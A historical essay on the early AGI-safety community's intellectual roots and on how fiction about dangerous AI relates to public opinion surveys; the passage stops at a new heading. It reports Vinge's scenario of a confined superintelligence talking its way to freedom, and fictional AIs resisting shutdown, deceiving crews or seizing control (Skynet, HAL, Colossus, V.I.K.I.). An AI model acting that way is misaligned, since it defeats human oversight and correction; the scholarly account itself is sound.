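# The early AGI-safety community of the 2000s: the Singularity Institute and the influence of science fiction

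## Ideas and groups before 2000

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American non-profit whose members argued that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity or save it. It began work in 2000 and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The writers, programmers and donors around it had mostly met on futurist mailing lists, and they addressed a public that knew dangerous machines mainly from films and novels. By the time they organised, their main argument was thirty-five years old, and several groups had been discussing it for most of a decade, usually optimistically.

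Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the range of intellectual tasks people can, rather than one narrow task such as chess. A superintelligence greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which a machine improves its own design and the improved machine improves it further. The Singularity is the supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans, though some writers have used the word to mean little more than very fast technical progress.

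### Good's argument of 1965

Alan Turing had already remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them at some stage to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas. The version that everyone quotes came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs like this:

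1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines still.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

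Most of this follows from the definition, but the argument depends on the fourth step, which requires each gain in intelligence to produce another gain of useful size in the next design. If every improvement were harder to find than the one before, progress could become very slow early on. Good gave no rate of improvement in the passage, but he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, though his guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks better today.

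Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he clearly thought building one would be good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) quoted the passage in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* but stopped just before the condition that the machine be docile.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge was a science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In March 1993 he presented an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. It did more than any other text to establish the current meaning of "singularity". Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it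 could arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and his main evidence for the prediction was that hardware was steadily improving.

Vinge took the word "singularity" from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essential change was the arrival of minds beyond ours, after which our models of the future would stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because those who tried to extrapolate honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

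Vinge was much more pessimistic than Good about control. He thought bans would fail because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that if one party outlawed them, another would get there first. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea of nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results with care. Vinge responded by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He thought built-in rules, like the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, were no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competition would favour unrestricted machines.

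Vinge thought the Singularity might lead to human extinction, and he did not think extinction was the most frightening possibility, given how people treat animals. He also wrote about immortality and a universe of benevolent gods, and said that one of his own wishes might be to become one. He was not certain of any of this. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come.

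### Forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate the computing power of the human brain. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that the retina does the work of about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is some 100,000 times larger, so he estimated its power at 100 million MIPS. According to his article *Rise of the Robots*, high-end desktop computers had recently reached 1,000 MIPS, which left a gap of a factor of 100,000, or about seventeen doublings. At the pace known as Moore's law, one doubling every eighteen months to two years, closing the gap would take twenty-five to thirty-four years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) accordingly expected cheap machines with enough power in the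 2020s. He expected robots to begin to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Computing power is not the same as intelligence, so Moravec had to connect the two. He argued that, historically, AI programs had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster computers. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this argument in an exchange with him (Hanson and Moravec 1998), asking why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one shouldn't give supercomputers to a few people and fire the rest.

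Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, reached similar conclusions after plotting exponential growth in several technologies besides computer chips. He expected people to merge with their machines and come close to immortality. According to Bostrom's history, Kurzweil's best-selling *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and Moravec's *Robot* of the same year took these ideas to a wider audience. Bostrom had argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the new century, again starting from estimates of the brain's processing power.

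### The groups of the 1990s

The keenest readers of these forecasts were transhumanists, people who hold that we should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. The liveliest group called themselves Extropians. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and Max More (1998) defined it in *The Extropian Principles* as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. An e-mail list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and a first conference in 1994.

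The extropians mailing list mattered most. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there. Bostrom remembers Hanson, the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney as being among its more thoughtful regulars, but says the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 256,000 messages over twenty years.

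Two other organisations overlapped with the Extropians. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, had founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any political views and meant to be more respectable to academics. The first volume of its journal included Moravec's hardware paper. *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), posted to the Extropians' mailing list, gave the paper's abstract and invited readers to join the association for free.

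Most of these people saw superintelligence as a hope before they saw it as a danger, largely because of the interests that had brought them together. These were life extension, space colonisation and cryonics (freezing the dead in the expectation that later medicine can revive them). All of these projects needed some enormous technical advance, and a machine that could invent anything would supply it. Many also hoped to become superhuman themselves by "uploading", or transferring their minds to computers. When Jim McClellan (1995) visited the Extropians for *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the London *Observer*, he met a man planning the body he would inhabit after uploading. Politics also encouraged this optimism. Early Extropianism was libertarian, and its principles included "dynamic optimism" and "boundless expansion". In Goertzel's telling, More thought that governments were holding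 back crucial research, a view that leads people to look for danger in delay.

No one surveyed the members, so this picture relies on their leaders' writings and on journalists who favored colorful details. The optimists also saw dangers. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had a long section on them, and Moravec expected robots to displace biological humanity altogether. But the Foresight Institute was concerned mainly with the risk from nanotechnology, and hardly anyone thought that someone should work out how to give a superintelligence good goals.

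### Bill Joy's article

General readers learned of the danger in April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written much of the software the internet ran on, so it was hard to call him an enemy of technology. He dated his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Until then he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were a near-term possibility.

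Joy's argument differs from Good's and Vinge's in that it barely involves an intelligence explosion. He worried about self-replication in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a robot or an engineered organism can copy itself and get out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations. The new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause mass destruction, by accident or on purpose. Advances in molecular electronics had persuaded him that Moore's law could continue for another thirty years, making machines a million times as powerful by 2030 (twenty doublings, at eighteen months each), enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec described.

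Joy considered several defences. Settling other planets would abandon most people and perhaps take the problem along. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the living world, but Joy feared that it might attack the living world itself. He therefore argued for relinquishment, meaning that humanity should choose not to develop the most dangerous technologies and should limit its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As precedents, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons and the later treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical arms. He acknowledged that relinquishing the new technologies would be harder, because companies were developing them for profit and inspectors would need access to company secrets. He called for inspection on an unprecedented scale and for scientists willing to blow the whistle.

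The article drew a great deal of attention. Joy had been on CNN by July, when Sid Karin (2000), the director of an American computing partnership, reported "a lot of buzz". That October, Douglas Dixon (2000) wrote about the article in *Manifest Technology* for a New Jersey newspaper, under the headline "Star Trek or Terminator?"

Few of those who replied in print accepted relinquishment. Bostrom summarizes the usual objections, which are that a ban is unrealistic, would deprive people of great benefits, and might raise the risk by driving the work underground or to less scrupulous countries. Vinge had made the last point seven years earlier. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000), published on the Extropy Institute's website, accused Joy of not having read earlier thinkers on the subject. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's concern about self-replication but rejected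 his remedy. The Singularity Institute, founded in the year of Joy's article, would instead propose building a machine that wanted to do good.

Other critics doubted the forecast itself. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social researcher Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists predicted an apocalypse. Protest, regulation and treaties had instead slowed nuclear power to a crawl. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of leaving society out of his forecast and of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first few were trivial. This is a fair criticism of his leap from a self-copying peptide to a robot species. Their argument is less reassuring if change comes too fast for protest and regulation to work, as Vinge had predicted.

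In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, disputed the argument from exponential progress. He granted that hardware improves exponentially but argued that software does not. Ten years earlier his laptop had indexed its files in an hour, while his new one, though faster in every way, needed all night. Part of the reason was mathematical, since doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. He also blamed what he called brittleness, meaning that programs break rather than adapt, and large ones accumulate old code that programmers are afraid to change. People would have to write the program that starts machines improving themselves, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He thought a Windows crash would probably stop robots from taking over. He feared instead that the very rich would buy near-immortality and become almost another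 species.

Lanier had found the weak point in arguments from hardware, and at least one member of the Extropians' own list, Dan Fabulich (2000), called his essay "a fantastically good piece of work". But the essay does not prove that the software is impossible. Lanier was extrapolating from fifty years of disappointing software, much as Moravec extrapolated from fifty years of improving chips, and Lanier conceded that unforeseen intellectual achievements could change the result. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, complained that critics could dismiss any AI achievement by pointing to goals not yet reached.

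### AI research at the time

Little in the laboratories of 2000 would have alarmed anyone. A computer had beaten the world chess champion, but Brown and Duguid wrote that the field was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Later systems have made that remark out of date on language, but it was hardly controversial at the time. Rodney Brooks of MIT, one of the best-known roboticists of the day, recalled in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that the mobile robots before his own would compute for fifteen minutes, move a couple of feet and stop to compute again. His project at the time, a humanoid called Cog, struck visitors as eerily human, although he said it had very little going on inside.

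AI research had also become less ambitious. Its founders had hoped to write common sense down as explicit representations, and Lanier thought that after decades of failure they had given up without admitting it. Lanier was hostile to the field, but Moravec, who was sympathetic to it, also believed that the founders had made "a giant mistake" in trying to derive intelligence from conscious thought alone.

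Researchers did not generally regard thinking machines as impossible. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, participants broadly agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, and most expected hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. But a forecast that distant, based on hardware trends, gave working scientists nothing to build or test, and the people who cared most about it also talked of having their heads frozen after death. That is probably enough to explain why so few researchers joined in. Joy wrote that in twenty-five years of designing software and processors, he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

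## Dangerous machines in fiction and their effect on public opinion

Little in an AI laboratory of 2000 resembled a mind, but filmgoers had been watching artificial minds for decades, and many of the famous ones were killers. Most of these belong to one of four plots: a slave revolt, a defence computer that turns on its makers, a machine caught between conflicting orders, or a set of built-in rules that fails. The plots differ in why the machine hurts people, how fast it acts and whether anyone can stop it. It is harder to determine whether they changed what the public believed.

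### Revolts and defence computers

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers. They labour without complaint until one of the factory's scientists, urged by a woman who pities them, makes them more like people. They then revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a Royal Society report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for all such stories and cites Isaac Asimov's name for the pattern, the "Frankenstein complex".

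*The Matrix* (1999) is set long after a revolt of this kind. The machines have won a war and keep people in pods as a source of power, while their minds experience a simulated city. In *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of short films that fills in the history, the conflict begins when a household robot kills its owner because he meant to scrap it.

Audiences learn from these stories that machines rebel for the same reasons slaves do, because they resent servitude or don't want to die. The grievance builds up over years, so there is time to notice it. The humans in Čapek's play die out, but the *Matrix* films end with a truce. A truce is possible because the machines want things that people can understand and bargain over.

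In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a sealed computer sole control of its nuclear missiles, so that human weakness cannot start a war. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. The machines start with simple multiplication and within hours reach mathematics that no human knows. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. At the end, Colossus announces that it will abolish war, famine and disease under its own rule, and its designer swears he will never accept this.

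Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, also runs a nation's weapons. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it learns at a "geometric rate", becomes self-aware within weeks of going online, and starts a nuclear war when its frightened operators try to shut it down. In the first film (1984), a soldier says that it decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. The war that follows is slower and more cinematic, with Skynet using metal skeletons to fight human soldiers for decades before it loses.

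Skynet acts to save itself, while Colossus is carrying out its assignment to prevent war. Of the well-known film machines, Colossus is closest to the one I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge described, because it outgrows its makers quickly and without hating them. But both stories depend on someone giving a computer control of the missiles. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a clever machine is safe as long as it has no weapons. Vinge attacked that assumption by imagining a confined machine that talks its way out.

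### Conflicting orders and failing rules

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It wrongly reports a fault in an antenna part, lip-reads two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, and kills four of the five crew. The film leaves HAL's reasons open, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year explains them. HAL's designers had built it to report information truthfully, and the mission's planners had then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who were awake. This contradiction caused HAL to make errors, and when the crew considered disconnecting it as a result, it defended itself.

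HAL does not want to rule anyone and does not become more intelligent. The events take place over days aboard one ship and end when the surviving astronaut removes HAL's memory modules one at a time. In this pattern, dangerous AI is a malfunction caused by secretive officials, and a determined person can shut it off.

Asimov disliked the Frankenstein plot and wrote about robots as engineered products with safety devices. The device was a set of rules, which he first stated in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). With the wording simplified, the Three Laws of Robotics are:

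1. A robot may not injure a human being, or allow one to come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless doing so would break either of the first two Laws.

The stories are mostly about how these rules go wrong. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. The robot's makers had also strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive. The order draws the robot toward the pool, and a chemical danger there drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance while the engineers' supplies fail. Finally, one of them walks out into the lethal heat. The First Law then overrides the other two, and the robot comes to save him.

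Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at Cambridge, calls Asimov's Laws of Robotics a storytelling device. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she said, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" and described the Laws' appearance in a 100-page US Navy report as "slightly terrifying."

The film *I, Robot* (2004) took its title and its Laws from Asimov's 1950 collection. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *I, Robot*, the studio added both to an existing script for a robot murder mystery. In Chicago in 2035, a computer called V.I.K.I. helps run the company that makes the world's robots. It cites humanity's wars as proof that robots must protect people from themselves, even if some people lose their lives or freedoms, and decides that robots may break the Laws to do so. The household robots seize the city in one night. A detective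 who distrusts robots destroys V.I.K.I. with the help of Sonny, a robot whose designer made him able to disregard the Laws.

Asimov had used almost the same idea in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the collection. Computers that manage the world economy conclude that the First Law must cover humanity as well as individuals, and they quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks this is wonderful. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction criticizes the film for showing an understanding of Asimov's questions about robots but hardly of his answers, and for replacing his pacifism and optimism with cynicism and violence.

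These stories treat motive more subtly than the revolt stories do, since a machine can do terrible things while trying to protect people. The endings are more comforting. In Asimov's stories an expert works out which rule caused the trouble, and in the film a brave man and a robot with feelings destroy the central computer. Neither suggests that people might get no chance to correct their first mistake. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main writer, included several of these conventions in a list of film clichés.

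Viewers also knew sympathetic machines, such as Data, the conscientious android of *Star Trek*, and the abandoned robot child of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001). The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts Western figures like the Terminator with Japan's Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is a child's friend. Friendly or not, the machines usually had bodies. The Royal Society gives a practical reason: film and television need something for actors to play.

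### Four hopes and four fears

Sorting stories by plot leaves out the hopes that make people build the machines in the first place. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality is the hope that AI will let people live much longer. Its fear is inhumanity, meaning that people lose their identity on the way.
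- Ease is a life free of work, and obsolescence is the fear of having become unnecessary.
- Gratification means that machines satisfy our desires, including the desire for company. The matching fear is alienation, in which people no longer need each other.
- Dominance is power over others by means of AI, and an uprising is what happens when that power turns on its owners.

Control connects the two halves of each pair. A machine that does all the work gives people ease if they can direct it and makes them obsolete if they can't. The *Terminator* films fit the last pair almost exactly, because Skynet starts as a weapon and becomes an enemy. The Extropians' hopes of uploading and endless life belong to the first pair. The Royal Society records that a researcher at one of the workshops behind its report presented an analysis of subtitles from more than 100,000 films, in which control, or the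 loss of it, was also a recurring motif in films about AI.

The scheme describes the hopes and fears expressed in stories from the English-speaking West, but it can't show how many people encountered or believed them. Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions can influence how AI is developed and regulated, even when they are far from the real technology. Testing that claim requires studying the public.

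### What the *New York Times* printed

The best record of public opinion about AI that covers the 2000s comes from the *New York Times*. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on everything the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million articles. About 8,000 paragraphs contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each of these paragraphs, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. One concern on the list was losing control of powerful AI, for which the study gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

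Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty-year period. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the last years as in the 1980s.

Readers of the *Times* in the institute's first decade would mostly have encountered AI as a set of products. The subjects that the newspaper's own keywords linked to AI included drones, vacuum cleaners, nanotechnology, military vehicles, dolls and longevity from 2000 to 2004, and voice recognition, search engines, games and emergency medical treatment from 2005 to 2009. The link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" had been strongest in the early 1990s, and "doomsday" appears among the characteristic keywords only for 2010 to 2015.

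The timing doesn't fit well with the view that films drove the concern. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, *The Matrix* in 1999 and *I, Robot* in 2004, but coverage of AI took off only in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz are unsure why. They note that the increase followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting. Films might still have prepared readers to take such a story seriously. The share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction also rose over the thirty years, but the two trends alone don't show which caused the other.

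The workers found only 231 mentions of the fear of losing control of AI in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Because the concern was so rare, the researchers counted a paragraph if even one worker ticked the box. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were mistakes. The tripling since the 1980s is probably real, but differences between single years in the 2000s would mean very little.

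A newspaper's coverage is also only an indirect measure of what its readers think. As a partial check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise the same fear in posts on Reddit, an online forum, and found a similar trend. But the posts dated from 2010 to 2015, so the check doesn't cover the institute's first decade.

### What people had seen, and what worried them

Most Americans had seen at least one of the films. Interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* telephoned 1,021 adults in February 2016 and asked them to choose the best film about artificial intelligence from a list. *I, Robot* won with 27 per cent, followed by *The Terminator* with 18. *A.I.* had 9 per cent, *RoboCop* 8 and *Blade Runner* 5. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* that 19 per cent had seen none of the listed films.

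About four in five respondents had seen at least one of the films, though a question about favourites can't show how many had seen each. In the same poll, 15 per cent called the effort to advance AI dangerous, while 53 per cent called it important. Asked whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, 30 per cent chose artificial intelligence and about two in three chose human intelligence. These results show that seeing such a film was not enough to make most people fear AI, although those who did worry might have worried less without the films.

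People also learn about AI from sources other than films. Kelley and colleagues questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and 40 per cent said they learned about AI from films or television shows, while 45 per cent named social media and 42 per cent named television reports and commentary. One American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". About 30 per cent of Americans gave answers that the researchers classed as worried, compared with 14 per cent of South Koreans and 9 per cent of Indians, although the researchers warn that Indian survey panels tend to give agreeable answers.

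In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears. Of their 1,078 respondents, the 85 per cent who had heard of AI saw eight short statements in random order, not labelled as hopes or fears. For each, they said whether they had come across the idea, whether it excited or concerned them on a ten-point scale, and how likely they thought it was. The table gives the percentages, counting only the three highest or three lowest points of a scale as a clear answer.

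| Theme | Statement, in brief | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine could let us live forever | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 |
| Ease | Computers do more of our daily tasks | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 |
| Obsolescence | Machines replace people in work and social life | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
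| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to people's | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 |

Of the ideas in the survey, only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Immortality, the Extropians' favourite hope, was among the less familiar, and fewer than one in five respondents thought it likely. Nearly half worried about an uprising, but more worried about being replaced by machines or preferring their company. The survey's statement about an uprising was that computers might become "more powerful than us". It did not mention a revolt, so someone who agreed could have been thinking of Skynet, of Good's argument, or of the power of large companies.

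One result of the survey suggests that fiction may have helped spread the idea. 48 per cent of men had heard of it, against 39 per cent of women, and Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because science fiction has mostly been aimed at adolescent boys. Fiction's influence is harder to see in the results for poorer and less educated respondents. They were less familiar with the idea, even though the researchers expected them to see the most pictures of the Terminator, which popular newspapers often use to illustrate stories about AI.

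When the researchers asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25 per cent of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, and some wrote only "scary" or "creepy". Just 14 people mentioned fiction, of whom six named *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*.

People mention fiction more often when asked for their first impressions of AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people (under 2 per cent) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 13 per cent described AI as dangerous or out of control. But the people who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than the others, and frequent viewers of the genre were no more likely to describe AI as a danger.

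Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. This is stronger evidence than a single survey because it shows who changed their minds. Watching science fiction predicted change only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans ended up more favourable to AI than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). Among science-fiction fans, those who often talked about technology ended up less favourable than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Together, such combinations added less than one percentage point to the variation the researchers could explain.

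Other surveys find connections that could run in either direction. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in 2020. Those who thought that films, television and games depict AI realistically were more likely to picture real AI as an apocalyptic robot or a romantic partner than as something that takes jobs or spies on people. The films may have given them these ideas, or people who already expected killer robots may have found films like *The Terminator* realistic. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found that science-fiction viewing even predicted support for a newer technology, AI programs that make images.

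### Experiments

To show that fiction causes fear, researchers have to choose at random who is exposed to it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, came close to this in a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse them of borrowing from films to frighten the public.

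Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, using the term "killer robots" with some respondents and "autonomous weapons" with others. Before giving their opinion, half the respondents answered questions about which science-fiction films they had seen, to put the films in their minds. The other half answered these questions afterwards. Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the label made no difference, and had concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had.

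People who had seen many science-fiction films were more opposed to the weapons. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could not control who had seen the films. Among the keenest viewers, those randomly assigned to answer the film questions first were more opposed. This is some evidence of cause, but it comes from a small part of the sample. The experiment also tested the effect of reminding people of the films rather than of watching them. If thirty years of *Terminator* films had made everyone a little more afraid, the experiment might not have detected it.

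Pictures can affect opinions of AI in the short term when the accompanying text has a similar message. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by James Bingaman and others in which participants saw images of either menacing AI, such as Skynet, or harmless helper robots, together with a text presenting AI as progress or as a danger. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the menacing images with the text about danger, and highest among those who saw the helper robots with the text about progress.

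A full-length film about a robot need not frighten its viewers. Appel and his colleagues showed some participants a film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, and the researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people readier to justify radical and even violent political action. It did not lower their trust in politics, although many had assumed it would. These experiments concerned dystopian fiction in general, not stories about machines in particular.

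A newer experiment suggests that stories could have mattered more in 2000 than in 2020. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine personalised scenarios that made a distant policy problem feel close. Compared with two control conditions, the exercise moved opinions on the cybersecurity of satellites by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations. It moved opinions on science funding, a far more familiar subject, by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller figure could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that imagination has the most effect where opinions are not yet settled. Few people in the early 2000s can have had a settled opinion about superhuman AI, which makes an effect of films more plausible, although the experiment covered different subjects and its method was not much like watching a film such as *The Matrix*.

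### Imagining a disaster and expecting one

Most of these studies examine whether fiction makes people dislike AI. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) instead examines what fiction makes easy to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become popular. The students first described a very bad and a very good future with AI, regardless of likelihood, and separately said what they expected.

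Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. They readily described bad futures, often modeled on *Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One student, asked to describe a distant negative future, answered only "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were vague or modest, with better health care and robots that do the dishes. One participant said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it.

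Most of the students did not expect the disasters they described. They thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and that anything similar was one or two hundred years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because they thought the films portrayed it so unfairly. The later group relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots.

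Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. They did not measure how often this happens. If it is common, films could have hurt the institute by making its subject familiar in a way that made its warnings seem ridiculous. Yudkowsky later wrote an essay against the opposite mistake of treating a story as evidence of what will happen.

Sixty students from one city don't represent the public, and they grew up with more dystopian films than their parents did. But British research on other emerging technologies reached a similar conclusion. According to Vicsek and Pinter, Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger reported in 2008 that people in discussion groups about these technologies used fiction mainly as shorthand or illustration, and seldom as a source of facts. In 2010 Kitzinger criticised what she called the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of dismissing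 public worries about risk by blaming them on science fiction.

By 2026 people had plenty of other reasons to worry about AI. A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement among American adults, and linked the concern to AI's use in work, politics and the military, and to data centres. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

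### The missing measurements

None of these researchers asked a national sample about AI during the 2000s. Fast and Horvitz looked for opinion polls to compare with their newspaper data, and the ones they cite date from 2015 and 2016. They describe such polls as recent and note that nobody had repeated them. Later surveys can't substitute for polls from the 2000s, because by then people had talked to Siri, read about self-driving cars and heard famous scientists warn about AI. Someone who feared AI in 2020 may have got the fear from any of these.

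The missing research is fairly simple. A poll repeated every few years from 1999 would have shown whether fear of AI rose before newspapers began writing about it. An experiment with *The Matrix* and a control film could have tested whether watching the film changed what people expected of real machines, and whether the change lasted. The release of *I, Robot* in July 2004, for which the institute prepared a publicity campaign, was an obvious occasion for a survey before and after, but no one seems to have carried one out.

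## How the Singularity Institute was founded, paid for and run

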